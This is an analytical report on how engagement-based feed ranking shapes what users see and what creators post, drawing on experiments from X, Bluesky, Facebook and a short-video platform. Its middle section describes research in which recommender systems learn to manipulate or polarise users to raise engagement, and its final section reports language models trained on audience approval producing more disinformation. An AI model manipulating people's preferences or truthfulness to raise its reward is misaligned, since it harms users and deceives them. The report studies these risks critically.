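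Across X as a whole, the posts with the most engagement mostly expressed values closer to those of Republicans, which could also explain the difference between the parties. Democrats would then see more posts they object to, even if they replied in the same way as Republicans. Epstein and colleagues say that an experiment still has to test whether replies cause the mismatch, and 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) also calls the reason for the party gap unclear. X has reduced the weight of a reply since autumn 2024, so the pattern found then may have changed.

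A feed can follow stated values more closely if users set them directly. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let users choose how much weight their feeds gave to different values. The resulting feeds matched the users' values and differed substantially from their engagement-based feeds. Epstein warned in Stanford's article that such a tool could echo personal tastes, much as the feed of preferred tweets did.

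### When a few people do most of the engaging

In Kleinberg's model the conflict is within each user, but conflict can also arise between users. If a small group does most of the liking and replying, an engagement-based feed will recommend what that group likes to people who have never shown any sign of sharing its taste.

An experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, supports this second explanation. William Brady and colleagues published it in *Nature* in May 2026, and Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes it. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans each used one of three randomly assigned feeds. One was chronological, another ranked posts by predicted engagement to imitate X and Meta, and the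 third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users. The team analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed the participants every week.

The engagement-based feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from Brady's business school, puts the increase in political posts alone at 57.3% after the election. The near-80% increase may therefore be due more to outrage than to politics in general.

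People with the engagement-based feed also came to think that their network was more hostile to the other party, and they overestimated this hostility. They were less accurate about what others thought of toxic posts, too, but the two university accounts disagree about the direction of the error. Northwestern quotes Brady as saying that these users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. Kellogg Insight reports the reverse, that they thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was. The Kellogg version makes more sense, because both accounts treat the result as a surprise, and the researchers had expected heavy exposure to make toxicity look normal. It also fits Brady's suggested explanation, which is that toxic posts often come with angry objections, and someone who sees these may conclude that the network disapproves.

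The engagement-based feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in the study engaged with the toxic or highly moralised posts. Few people write such posts and few respond to them, but the ranking uses those responses to select what everyone else sees. Similarly, in Epstein's data from X, posts that were popular across the platform matched users' values less well than posts those users had liked or reposted.

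The experiment suggests that changing the feed can be part of a remedy. Showing less from a few loud accounts helped, which would be unlikely if the trouble lay only in people's impulses, because the remaining posts would soon have tempted them in the same way. Compared with people who had the engagement-based feed, those with the "diversified extremity" feed saw less toxic and outraged content and judged more accurately what others thought of toxic posts. After the election, they also reported enjoying Bluesky more.

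It is hard to tell how much of this came from reducing the influence of accounts that engagement-based ranking usually favours, because descriptions of the feed differ. Kellogg Insight stresses that the algorithm did only this and did not moderate content. Northwestern University says the feed pushed down very frequent posters but also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely. If Northwestern's description is right, the researchers built part of the fall in toxicity into the feed. The better judgements and greater enjoyment would still be real effects of the feed.

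Bluesky's users lean left and may react differently from people on a platform where the parties are more evenly matched. Two months is also a short time for behaviour to change. The researchers wrote their own engagement-based algorithm, so the exact percentages may not apply to X or Facebook, whose systems are trained on far more data.

### What hiding toxic posts costs a platform

A platform earns money from attention, so it might keep showing toxic posts that its users don't enjoy. Whether it profits from this depends on how people behave when the posts disappear. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube who installed a browser extension. After two weeks of recording, the extension hid toxic text from a random part of the group for six weeks, without notice.

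The extension used software to predict what share of people would call each post or comment toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. It hid anything with a predicted share above 0.3, according to the paper, though ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), by one of the researchers, gives the threshold as 0.2. This removed 7% of what these users would have seen and lowered the content's average toxicity by 73%.

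An index of engagement combining time, clicks, posts, advertisements and other measures fell by only 0.054 standard deviations across the three platforms. The effect was strongest on Facebook, where people spent 1.3 minutes (9.2%) less per day and saw 27% fewer advertisements, compared with 6% fewer on Twitter. The users' own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, even though the extension never hid anything they wrote.

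Hiding 7% of any feed might reduce engagement, whatever the posts contain. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reply that the mix of topics hardly changed, and that a separate Facebook experiment cut the amount of like-minded content without reducing the time people spent. Hiding an equal number of harmless posts from a comparison group would have tested this more directly.

Their second experiment avoids the problem because nobody's feed lost any posts. They varied the toxicity of the posts they showed to 4,120 people. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points (18%) more likely to open the comments, although they knew it would earn them nothing extra. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts later. They found only suggestive evidence that people wanted more for reading a hateful post than a similar neutral one. People wanted no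 more for reading a post with swearing than for reading a milder version, and they found the post with swearing more entertaining. A click on a toxic post may therefore come from someone who enjoys it or from someone who would have paid to avoid it.

Brady thinks the supposed trade-off between less divisive content and keeping users may be overstated. He bases this mainly on how much people said they enjoyed the platform, while the browser experiment found a fall in engagement by measuring time and advertisements. Both results can hold, because people can enjoy a feed more and use it less, as Kleinberg's model predicts when posts become less compulsive. The fall may also depend on whether hostile posts are hidden or only moved down the feed. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving them down did not reduce liking and sharing.

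Some of the lost attention went to competitors. People whose extension hid toxic posts spent 1.8 minutes more per day on other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit. A company that hides toxic posts when its rivals don't therefore loses advertising revenue, while those rivals gain visitors whose own posts have become less toxic.

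## How a feed learns from behaviour it has shaped

A ranking that favours angry posts determines which posts people can click on, and their clicks become data for the next version of the ranking. In this feedback loop, the system shows some posts, records what users do with them, retrains its model on those records, and uses the new model to choose the next posts. A post that never appears leaves no record, so the system learns most about what it already shows.

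### How a slight preference takes over a feed

Suppose a user clicks on 55% of the posts she sees about topic A and 45% of those about topic B. Her feed starts with 50 posts about each. After every 100 posts, the system sets each topic's share of the feed to its share of her clicks. The first 100 posts bring 27.5 clicks on A and 22.5 on B, so A gets 55% of the next 100. Those bring 30.25 clicks on A and 20.25 on B, which raises A's share to about 60%.

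| Rounds completed | A's share of the feed | A's share of her clicks on that feed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% |
| 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 65% |
| 3 | 65% | 69% |
| 5 | 73% | 77% |
| 10 | 88% | 90% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of A to B by 55/45, or about 1.22, so after ten rounds the feed has more than seven posts about A for every one about B. The user's tastes never changed, but anyone who looked only at her clicks would think she liked A nine times as much as B. The platform has gained little, since she now clicks on 54 of every hundred posts, compared with 50 at the start.

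The system in this example counts clicks without allowing for how often it showed each topic. Dividing clicks by showings would correct this mistake and give the true rates of 55% and 45%. Large platforms largely avoid the mistake by predicting the chance of a click on each post. But even with both rates exactly right, a system that simply maximised clicks would show only topic A. Topic B stays in the feed only if engineers add something else, such as X's penalty for posts that resemble those already chosen, or exploration, which means showing some posts mainly to find out how users react.

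### When likes and shares count extra

In the example, one user's clicks change only her own feed. On a large platform, users also change what others see. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models this effect mathematically.

Users in the model want to learn about something uncertain, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. The truth is a point on a line. The users' initial opinions and the news items both form bell curves around it, so most are fairly close to the truth. Users arrive one after another, and each clicks on one item in a list. Before clicking, they can see which side an item takes but not how extreme it is. More than half prefer items from their own side, while the rest prefer the other side or have no preference. Users are also more likely to click on items near the top of the list.

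After reading the item, a user may "highlight" it, which stands for liking or sharing. She does this only if the item is close to her own opinion and she is the type of person who highlights things. The model assumes that people with more extreme opinions are more likely to be this type. In its simplest version, the probability is:

1 − e^(−z²/2)

Here z is the distance of the user's opinion from the centre, in standard deviations. The probability is zero for a user at the centre, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

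The platform ranks items by popularity. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a highlight adds a further η, a weight the platform chooses. Suppose a moderate item has 100 clicks and 2 highlights, while an extreme one has 80 clicks and 20 highlights. If η is 0, the moderate item leads by 100 to 80. If η is 5, the extreme item leads by 180 to 110. Ranking higher then brings the extreme item more clicks, and some of the people who click also highlight it.

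After many users, the clicks settle into a pattern that Germano and colleagues approximate as:

clicks on items at point y ∝ (1 + η × h(y)) × f(y)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The term f(y) is how common items are at that point, and h(y) is how many highlights an item there would attract if the ranking had no influence. When η is zero, clicks follow the supply of news, most of which is near the truth. As η grows, clicks increasingly follow highlights, which peak on either side of the truth.

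In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the paper's measure of misinformation, the average distance between the truth and the items people clicked on, from 2.4 to 3.6. Its measure of polarisation, based on the gap between what the two sides clicked on, rose from 1.8 to 2.8. Engagement also rose, because the users who highlight most could more easily find items they agreed with. A platform that sets η to maximise engagement therefore increases misinformation and polarisation without intending to.

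This result depends on who does the highlighting. If everyone is equally likely to highlight, a higher η still raises engagement but reduces misinformation and polarisation, because most users are close to the truth and highlight items that are close to it too. Germano and colleagues think the harmful case fits political news. They cite data on more than 10 million American Facebook users, in which shared stories about politics and national affairs cluster towards the ideological extremes, while shared stories about sport and entertainment do not. They also report survey evidence that extremism rose after Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" change, which they treat as a rise in η. The model covers only what people click on, not how far reading it changes their opinions.

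The paper then adds personalisation. The platform divides users into left and right and gives each group its own ranking, in which the other group's clicks and highlights count for less. Reducing their weight shows each group more of its own side, which raises engagement and polarisation further, even when everyone is equally likely to highlight. Misinformation hardly changes, because the items each group gains from its own side are about as far from the truth as those it loses from the other.

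Germano and colleagues propose countering the platform's incentive with an "engagement tax", which the platform would pay on every highlight. If the tax rate is τ (tau), the platform would maximise clicks + highlights − τ × highlights. The regulator wouldn't have to ban anything or judge whether posts are true. They conclude that a higher tax would lead the platform to choose a lower η.

In the basic model, however, the platform's response would change abruptly when the tax passes 1. Each user clicks exactly once, so the total number of clicks is fixed, and the platform's profit is that total plus (1 − τ) times the number of highlights. The platform therefore still gains by raising η as far as it can if the tax is below 1, but gains by cutting η to zero if the tax is above 1. Real platforms can also gain or lose clicks, so they might adjust more gradually. A general tax would also cover likes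 for sport and comedy, which cause no harm in the model, so Germano and colleagues suggest different rates for different subjects. They also warn that a platform might make up for a lower η by personalising more.

### An experiment with rankings that change

Germano and Gómez also worked with D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues on an experiment that tested a similar model with people, reported in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025). They first checked the model's assumptions about behaviour. They recruited 432 Americans online, balanced by gender and party. Each participant saw ten news items on each of four topics: gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. The items on a topic all covered the same event, and two came from outlets at each of five points between the far left and the far right.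 Participants clicked on one item, read it, and said whether they would like or share it on social media.

The items appeared in random order, so the researchers could measure the effect of position. An item was 1.09 times as likely to get a click as a similar one just below it, so the top item had about twice the chance of the bottom one. People also favoured items that matched their own views. About half of the people at either extreme said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30–40% of everyone else. This supports the assumption that extreme users highlight more, but the difference is much smaller than in the formula above, where people at the centre never highlight anything.

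In the second stage, 1,534 people each saw a ranking as the previous participants had left it. In one condition, everyone shared a ranking based only on clicks. In the other, participants on the left, centre and right had a separate ranking for each group, and a like or share added 100 to an item's popularity, while a click added 1. The researchers ran each condition three times per topic, for a total of 24 runs of about 250 interactions each, and analysed roughly the last 200 interactions of each run.

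| Average position in the list (a low number is near the top) | Extreme left items | Centre items | Extreme right items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ranking, clicks only | 6.0 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| Left users' ranking, likes and shares rewarded | 4.1 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| Right users' ranking, likes and shares rewarded | 7.7 | 5.5 | 3.2 |

In the personalised condition, people on both the left and the right clicked about 20% more on extreme items from their own side and 15–20% less on centrist news. People at the centre clicked much as before. The news people chose became more extreme on all four topics, though the shift was not statistically significant for climate change. The gap between left and right grew on every topic except gender policies.

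The experiment shows that a ranking rule can change what people read within a few hundred interactions. Its significance tests probably overstate the evidence because they treat every click as independent. Clicks in the same run influence one another through the ranking, and each condition had only three runs per topic. The researchers also changed personalisation and the reward for likes and shares together, so the human data can't show which mattered more. Their simulations suggest that personalisation did more to separate the two sides. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone's opinions changed. It also required participants to choose one of ten political items every time, while a real user could skip them all and look at something non-political.

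### A sleep reminder that raised late-night use

Commercial systems learn from far more than counts of clicks and likes. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform ran a campaign against watching videos late at night, using short clips in which 28 celebrities kindly told viewers to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform raised the clips' scores between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

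The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During that week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the campaign group than in the comparison group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Only 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, as did 2% of the comparison group. The researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign. The effect outlasted the campaign, with total use staying nearly 1% higher for six weeks and late-night use still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

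Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. Before the campaign, the system rarely showed celebrity videos to some users who would have enjoyed them, so these users had few chances to reveal that taste. A reminder gave them a chance, and the system used their reactions as training data to make their later feeds suit them better.

In the eight weeks after the campaign, the campaign group's feeds recommended a different mix of content from the comparison group's. The share of recommendations was 3.9% larger for games, 2.5% larger for anime and 0.6% larger for celebrity entertainment, but 1.3% smaller for current affairs and 2.4% smaller for books. In general, categories that celebrity fans had already tended to watch gained the most.

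Users became more likely to play what the system offered in almost every category. If the celebrities had acted as advertisements for their kind of entertainment, the increase should have been mainly in those categories. Users didn't watch more live streams, which the campaign's change to the short-video ranking did not cover. They might have done so if they had grown fonder of the whole app.

Because the platform chose the users at random, the campaign almost certainly raised use. The explanation is less certain, since the researchers could see what the system recommended but not what it had learned. Games gained much more than celebrity entertainment, which would be odd if the system had mainly learned that users liked celebrities. The extra viewing may also have given the system more to learn from, because someone who stays up until three in the morning leaves more records of what she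 watches at that hour. The theory also predicts the largest changes for people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

The campaign directly changed at most one video in a daily feed of about 400. If Luo and colleagues are right, a commercial system can make even such a small change last by learning from how people react to it. Their study concerns viewing time, not politics. In their account, the system found a taste people already had, but it could also gain by giving them a new one.

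### Would a recommender learn to change its users?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell put forward this hypothesis in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that social media algorithms typically maximise the chance of a click, and that the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to find posts that the user likes. The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) quotes and questions this passage. Russell added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He made a similar argument in his BBC Reith Lectures, according to Computing's *Social media*, saying that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to maximise its own reward.

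Whether a system has this incentive depends on how far ahead its objective extends. Suppose a user clicks on 40% of posts from her own political side and 10% of posts from the other. Seeing five posts from the other side would annoy her enough to raise her click rate on her own side's posts to 60%. If the objective covers only the next five posts, showing her own side is better, with 2 expected clicks against 0.5. Over thirty posts, showing only her own side brings 12 expected clicks, but showing five posts from the other side and then 25 from her own brings 15.5.

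A system that predicts the reaction to each post separately has a short-term objective, because it gives a post no credit for making later clicks more likely. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time, can give that credit.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested a situation much like this example. They call manipulating people's opinions to increase long-term engagement "user tampering". In their account, a system can learn to tamper if its recommendations affect users' opinions in a way that would raise its reward. It does tamper if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect opinions.

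The simulation had five users, ranging from strongly left to strongly right, and three sources of posts: left, centre and right. The strongly left user began by clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Whenever users on either side saw a post from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, then chose thirty posts for each user.

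For left-wing users, the software learned to start with centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's side. It then showed mainly right-wing posts, although these attracted few clicks. In the second half it returned to left-wing posts, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on simulated users who were not part of its training. It did not try to polarise the centrist, because in this simulation that would not have increased clicks.

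Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a much cruder recommender, which chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then used only the one with the best record. It performed about as well as the manipulative software, though its random choices would also have polarised users slightly. They find it worrying that the software kept learning to manipulate users when this milder approach was available. The result also suggests that a company could avoid the worst manipulation with little loss in performance, if real users behave like the simulated ones.

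### The cost of leaving preferences alone

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2022), including Dragan and Russell, asked how a company could detect changes in users' preferences before releasing a new system. They trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, then used it to predict how the users' preferences would change under a different recommender. Its predictions were almost as good as those of a method given the simulation's true rules.

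The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that suited what the feed showed them. Users with certain preferences also behaved less randomly, which made them easier for the recommender to satisfy. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users who started with similar preferences strongly towards one of these easier sets of preferences. A recommender that maximised only immediate engagement pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly. When users received random posts instead, their preferences stayed more varied and drifted the other way.

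The researchers scored the posts that users chose by the users' preferences at the time, by their original preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if they had been shown random posts.

| Recommender's objective | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by original preferences | Value by preferences under random posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
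| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement plus both other measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement looks best if the company measures only engagement. But what users ended up choosing was worth nothing by their original preferences. Adding the other two measures to the objective largely prevented this. Engagement fell by 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but that few companies would accept willingly.

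*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that a short-term objective is not enough to stop a system from influencing users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm itself causes. A recommender can improve its accuracy by predicting better, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The incentive to change them may be hidden, meaning that the training method gives the software no way to learn to act on it.

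The researchers tested this with a simple game in which software repeatedly chose between two actions. One action lost half a point immediately but gained a full point in the next round. Software trained to maximise only the current round's points should avoid that action, and with ordinary training it almost always did. They then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Copies that had chosen the action earlier were now receiving the extra point, so they tended to survive. The software often ended up giving up points now to gain more later, although each copy was trained to maximise only the current round's points.

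The same selection among copies had a similar effect in a simulated news service, where seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic. The recommender became accurate sooner, and its users' interests changed faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving the copies between separate groups of users, so that no copy could benefit from its own earlier influence. Moving the copies worked in the simple game but not in the news service.

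Companies also select among systems when they run A/B tests and keep the version with the most engagement. A version that made users easier to please during a two-week test could win for that reason, even if its engineers had given it a short-term objective. The incentive could therefore get into a system without anyone choosing it, though the simulations don't cover this case.

### From simulations to real platforms

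In all of these simulations, the researchers decided in advance that recommendations would change users, and how. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, posts from the other side push people back towards their own, whereas in Krueger's news service, people become more interested in whatever they see. A strategy that works in one would fail in the other. The simulations therefore show that software can find an easy way to manipulate users if one exists, but not that one exists for real people.

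Kasirzadeh and Evans call their simulation highly abstracted. Carroll and colleagues say they chose conditions in which a recommender that optimises for the long term would act on its incentive to change users' preferences. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind happens in practice.

Sceptics think Russell's claim is far too confident for such evidence. Part of the problem is that he describes the algorithms as maximising clicks, but a system that learns only to predict the next click gains nothing from making later ones more predictable. The argument applies better to reinforcement learning, which some companies use. Carroll and colleagues mention work by YouTube and Meta that significantly improved performance. But software trained this way may mostly repeat what has worked before, without ever finding a long-term strategy for changing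 someone's politics.

It would be hard for a real system to learn to make users more extreme so that they are easier to satisfy. The simulated users changed within thirty posts, and always according to the same rule. A real post may have a tiny effect on someone's opinions over several months, during which she also talks to friends, reads the news and perhaps loses her job. The system records what she does with posts, not what she believes, so it has little evidence of the effect. Training would also favour this strategy only if showing people extreme content made their clicks more predictable.

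Even a clear trend in a platform's data could mislead. If its users become more extreme on average, the feed may have changed them, or it may have driven moderate users away. Krueger's news service included both processes, and both made the remaining users easier to predict. The sleep-reminder study raises a similar problem, because people who start watching more of something may have developed a new taste, or they may have already had the taste but lacked the chance to show it.

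These objections are also largely theoretical, and a lack of measurements doesn't show that the effect is absent. In Brady's Bluesky experiment, eight weeks of an engagement-based feed did not significantly change how people behaved, which is a little evidence against large, rapid changes. But the researchers didn't design that feed to learn how to increase engagement over the long term.

A platform could test the hypothesis more directly by randomly assigning users to a recommender trained for either long-term or immediate engagement. After several months, it could show both groups the same random selection of posts for a while. If the groups still clicked on different things, and equal numbers of people had left each group, the recommenders would have changed the users as well as their feeds.

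## What ranking teaches the people who post

A user who ignores her recommendations or switches to a chronological feed can still see more angry posts than before, because the people she follows have started writing them. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that debates about feeds tend to miss this effect on what people post. He describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment" in which some messages spread further than others, people who post notice which ones do, and the supply of posts slowly changes for everyone.

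Milli and colleagues showed that Twitter's ranking gave angry tweets extra exposure. Whether posters respond by writing more of them is a separate question.

### Learning from likes and shares

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of them had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court hearings, and the rest about a passenger forcibly removed from a United Airlines plane. The researchers used 26,000 tweets labelled by people to train software to recognise moral outrage. A tweet counted as outrage if its author reacted to a perceived moral violation with feelings such as anger or disgust, and blamed someone or wanted them punished.

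The researchers then compared how much outrage a user expressed each day with the likes and shares her outrage had received the day before. They adjusted for how often she tweeted, how many followers she had, her outrage over the past week and the feedback on her other tweets. When feedback for outrage doubled, users expressed 2–3% more of it the next day.

Brady and colleagues argue that such a small effect can still matter across a whole network, or for a politician whose feedback jumps far more than twofold. But the effect can't simply compound from day to day, because the likes would have to keep doubling. Long-standing users also reacted less to recent feedback, perhaps because they had done most of their learning years earlier. If so, the estimate is too low for newcomers.

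Records like these can't prove that likes cause outrage, so the team ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network. For some, three-quarters of the tweets expressed outrage, and for the others all were neutral. Participants then tried to earn likes by choosing 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes on average, and people chose it increasingly often. Those who had seen the angry feed favoured outrage by odds of about five to one on their first choice, before they had received any likes, so they had learned the norm just by reading.

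In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes for people who had seen the neutral feed, and these people learned to post neutral tweets. People might therefore learn to post more calmly if a ranking rewarded calm posts. But the researchers had told participants to pursue likes, while people on Twitter also post to inform, show off or annoy others.

In *From likes to trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) review further evidence that people learn from such rewards, and add that sharing attention-grabbing posts can become a habit. In their own studies, changing the feedback users received reduced misinformation without reducing engagement.

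All this concerns likes and shares rather than ranking. Ranking can affect likes, because a post that the feed shows to more people can collect more of them. But outrage might also get extra likes in a chronological feed, and Brady's data don't separate that effect from the effect of ranking.

People who post also act on what they believe about the algorithm. Shim and Jhaver (2026), in *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, cite research in which some creators thought recommendations favoured provocative content and adjusted their work to suit. Such a belief can change what people post even if it is wrong.

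### Ruder politicians

Politicians have more reason than most people to pay attention to their likes. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) scored 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress for the probability that a reader would find them rude or disrespectful. The average rose 23% between 2009 and 2019, from 11.8% to 14.5%. Ruder newcomers don't fully explain the rise, because individual politicians also became ruder. Uncivil tweets earned more likes and retweets, and politicians who received an especially strong response to incivility tended to become more uncivil afterwards. According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers found no similar rise in speeches on the floor of the House, so a general decline in politicians' manners is a less likely explanation.

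Twitter as a whole was getting ruder too. The score for a sample of ordinary American tweets rose by 28% over the same period, from 21.1% to 27.0%. Frimer and colleagues found that the trend in Congress remained after they adjusted for this. The rise in Congress was steepest among liberal Democrats, mostly because of their reactions to President Trump. Politicians probably learned something from likes, but the study can't show how much of the 23% rise is due to that.

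The people who like politicians' posts are not a representative sample of voters. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* examined 6,135 tweets by US senators and found that tweets that dismissed opponents received more likes and retweets than tweets that engaged with them constructively. When asked, the broader public if anything preferred the constructive tweets. A senator who treats likes as a measure of public opinion will therefore wrongly conclude that voters prefer her to dismiss her opponents.

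Feedback can also influence which subjects politicians raise. In *How Politicians Learn from Citizens' Feedback*, Schöll, Gallego and Le Mens modelled 1.5 million tweets by Spanish MPs, assuming that politicians pay more attention to issues that get a positive response. They found that citizens gave female politicians more positive feedback for writing about gender. This learning could lead an MP to specialise in a subject without making her angrier.

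### What European parties told Facebook

Documents that Frances Haugen leaked contain direct testimony about ranking. In 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that drew comments and reshares. A team of its researchers then visited several European countries and reported back in April 2019. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that one Polish party's social media managers said the new algorithm had led them to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to about 80% negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "ultimately 'you use what works'".

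Some parties said that the change had even affected their policies. The report, as quoted in CBS News' *European political parties complained Facebook is forcing them to take more extreme policy positions*, recorded their strong feeling that it had "forced them to skew negative" and so led them towards more extreme positions. Publishers had similar complaints. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook in 2018 that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One successful post, a list of things that almost all white people are supposedly guilty of saying, had attracted 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it.

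This is good evidence of motive, because the parties were describing their own decisions and admitting to negative campaigning makes them look bad. But nobody had checked the 80% figure, so it is weak evidence of scale. Parties and publishers also had reasons to blame Facebook. A party could use the algorithm to excuse attacks it might have made anyway, and BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018.

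An outside check gave mixed results. For a Washington Post article republished by Stars and Stripes (2021), the Polish analyst Dominik Batorski examined the main parties' official Facebook pages. Negative posts became more likely to receive many shares after 2018, so the incentive the parties described seems to have been real. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Neither party's pattern fits the story of the unnamed party, though another party's might. Much of the abuse also appeared on pages with no official link to a party.

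Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local party pages in the United States that found a shift in the Republicans' favour towards the end of 2018. One of the researchers said they couldn't identify the cause without seeing the algorithm.

### A model of clickbait and quality

Posters also compete with one another, which can produce results that none of them would choose. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this as a game between two or more creators, who each make one post and decide how much effort to put into quality and how much into "gaming tricks", such as sensational headlines or offensive language. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Readers like quality, dislike tricks, and refuse any post that is worth less to them than doing something else. The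 platform recommends the post with the highest engagement score among those a reader would accept. A creator gains only if the platform recommends her post, but she spends the effort of making it either way.

In a simplified model, a plain post is worth 2 to a reader. Each unit of quality adds 1, and each unit of clickbait subtracts 1. The engagement score is quality plus clickbait, and clickbait takes almost no effort to add.

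| Post | Quality | Clickbait | Engagement score | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cheap clickbait | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Good article with clickbait | 3 | 5 | 8 | 0 |

The good article wins because its quality lets the creator add more clickbait before the reader gives up. So quality and clickbait rise together at equilibrium, where no creator can gain by changing strategy alone. Immorlica and colleagues found the same correlation in the tweets Milli's team had collected.

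Readers gain nothing from the better article, because the clickbait cancels out the added quality. If the platform chose posts at random, creators would gain nothing from effort or tricks, so everyone would publish plain posts and readers would get 2. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendations.

Making clickbait harder to produce can lower the average quality of posts. Suppose a recommendation is worth 9 units of effort to a creator, and each unit of quality takes 1. If clickbait takes no effort, she can produce up to 9 units of quality before the effort outweighs the reward. If each unit of clickbait takes 0.5, she can produce only about 5.3 units of quality, because she also has to produce the 7.3 units of clickbait that the reader will tolerate at that quality.

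The model assumes that readers can judge a post before opening it, but real clickbait often misleads them. It also assumes that tricks raise engagement. In an experiment with 203 adults, *The clickbait paradox* (Vijaykumar, 2026) found that people said they were less likely to like, comment on or share posts in a clickbait style. However, they were rating mock posts, and YouTube's early experience suggests that people click on things they would not admit to wanting.

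A platform could also refuse to show anything below a minimum quality. In the model from *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), this partly restores the incentive to make good posts. Able creators do just enough to qualify, and the rest give up.

### Language models trained to please an audience

Companies, campaigns and influencers increasingly use language models to write their messages, and they can train these models directly on what audiences like. El and Zou (2025) simulated this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small models, Qwen and Llama. They instructed the models to stay truthful when writing sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played each reader using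 a different personal profile. El and Zou then trained the models to imitate the winning versions and, in one variant, to predict the readers' comments as well.

The table shows the results for the variant that included readers' comments. An untrained model competing against itself would win 50% of the time, so a gain of 7.5 points means the trained model beat the untrained one 57.5% of the time. GPT-4o checked the messages for problems.

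| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Problem | Messages with the problem, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Populist rhetoric | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% |
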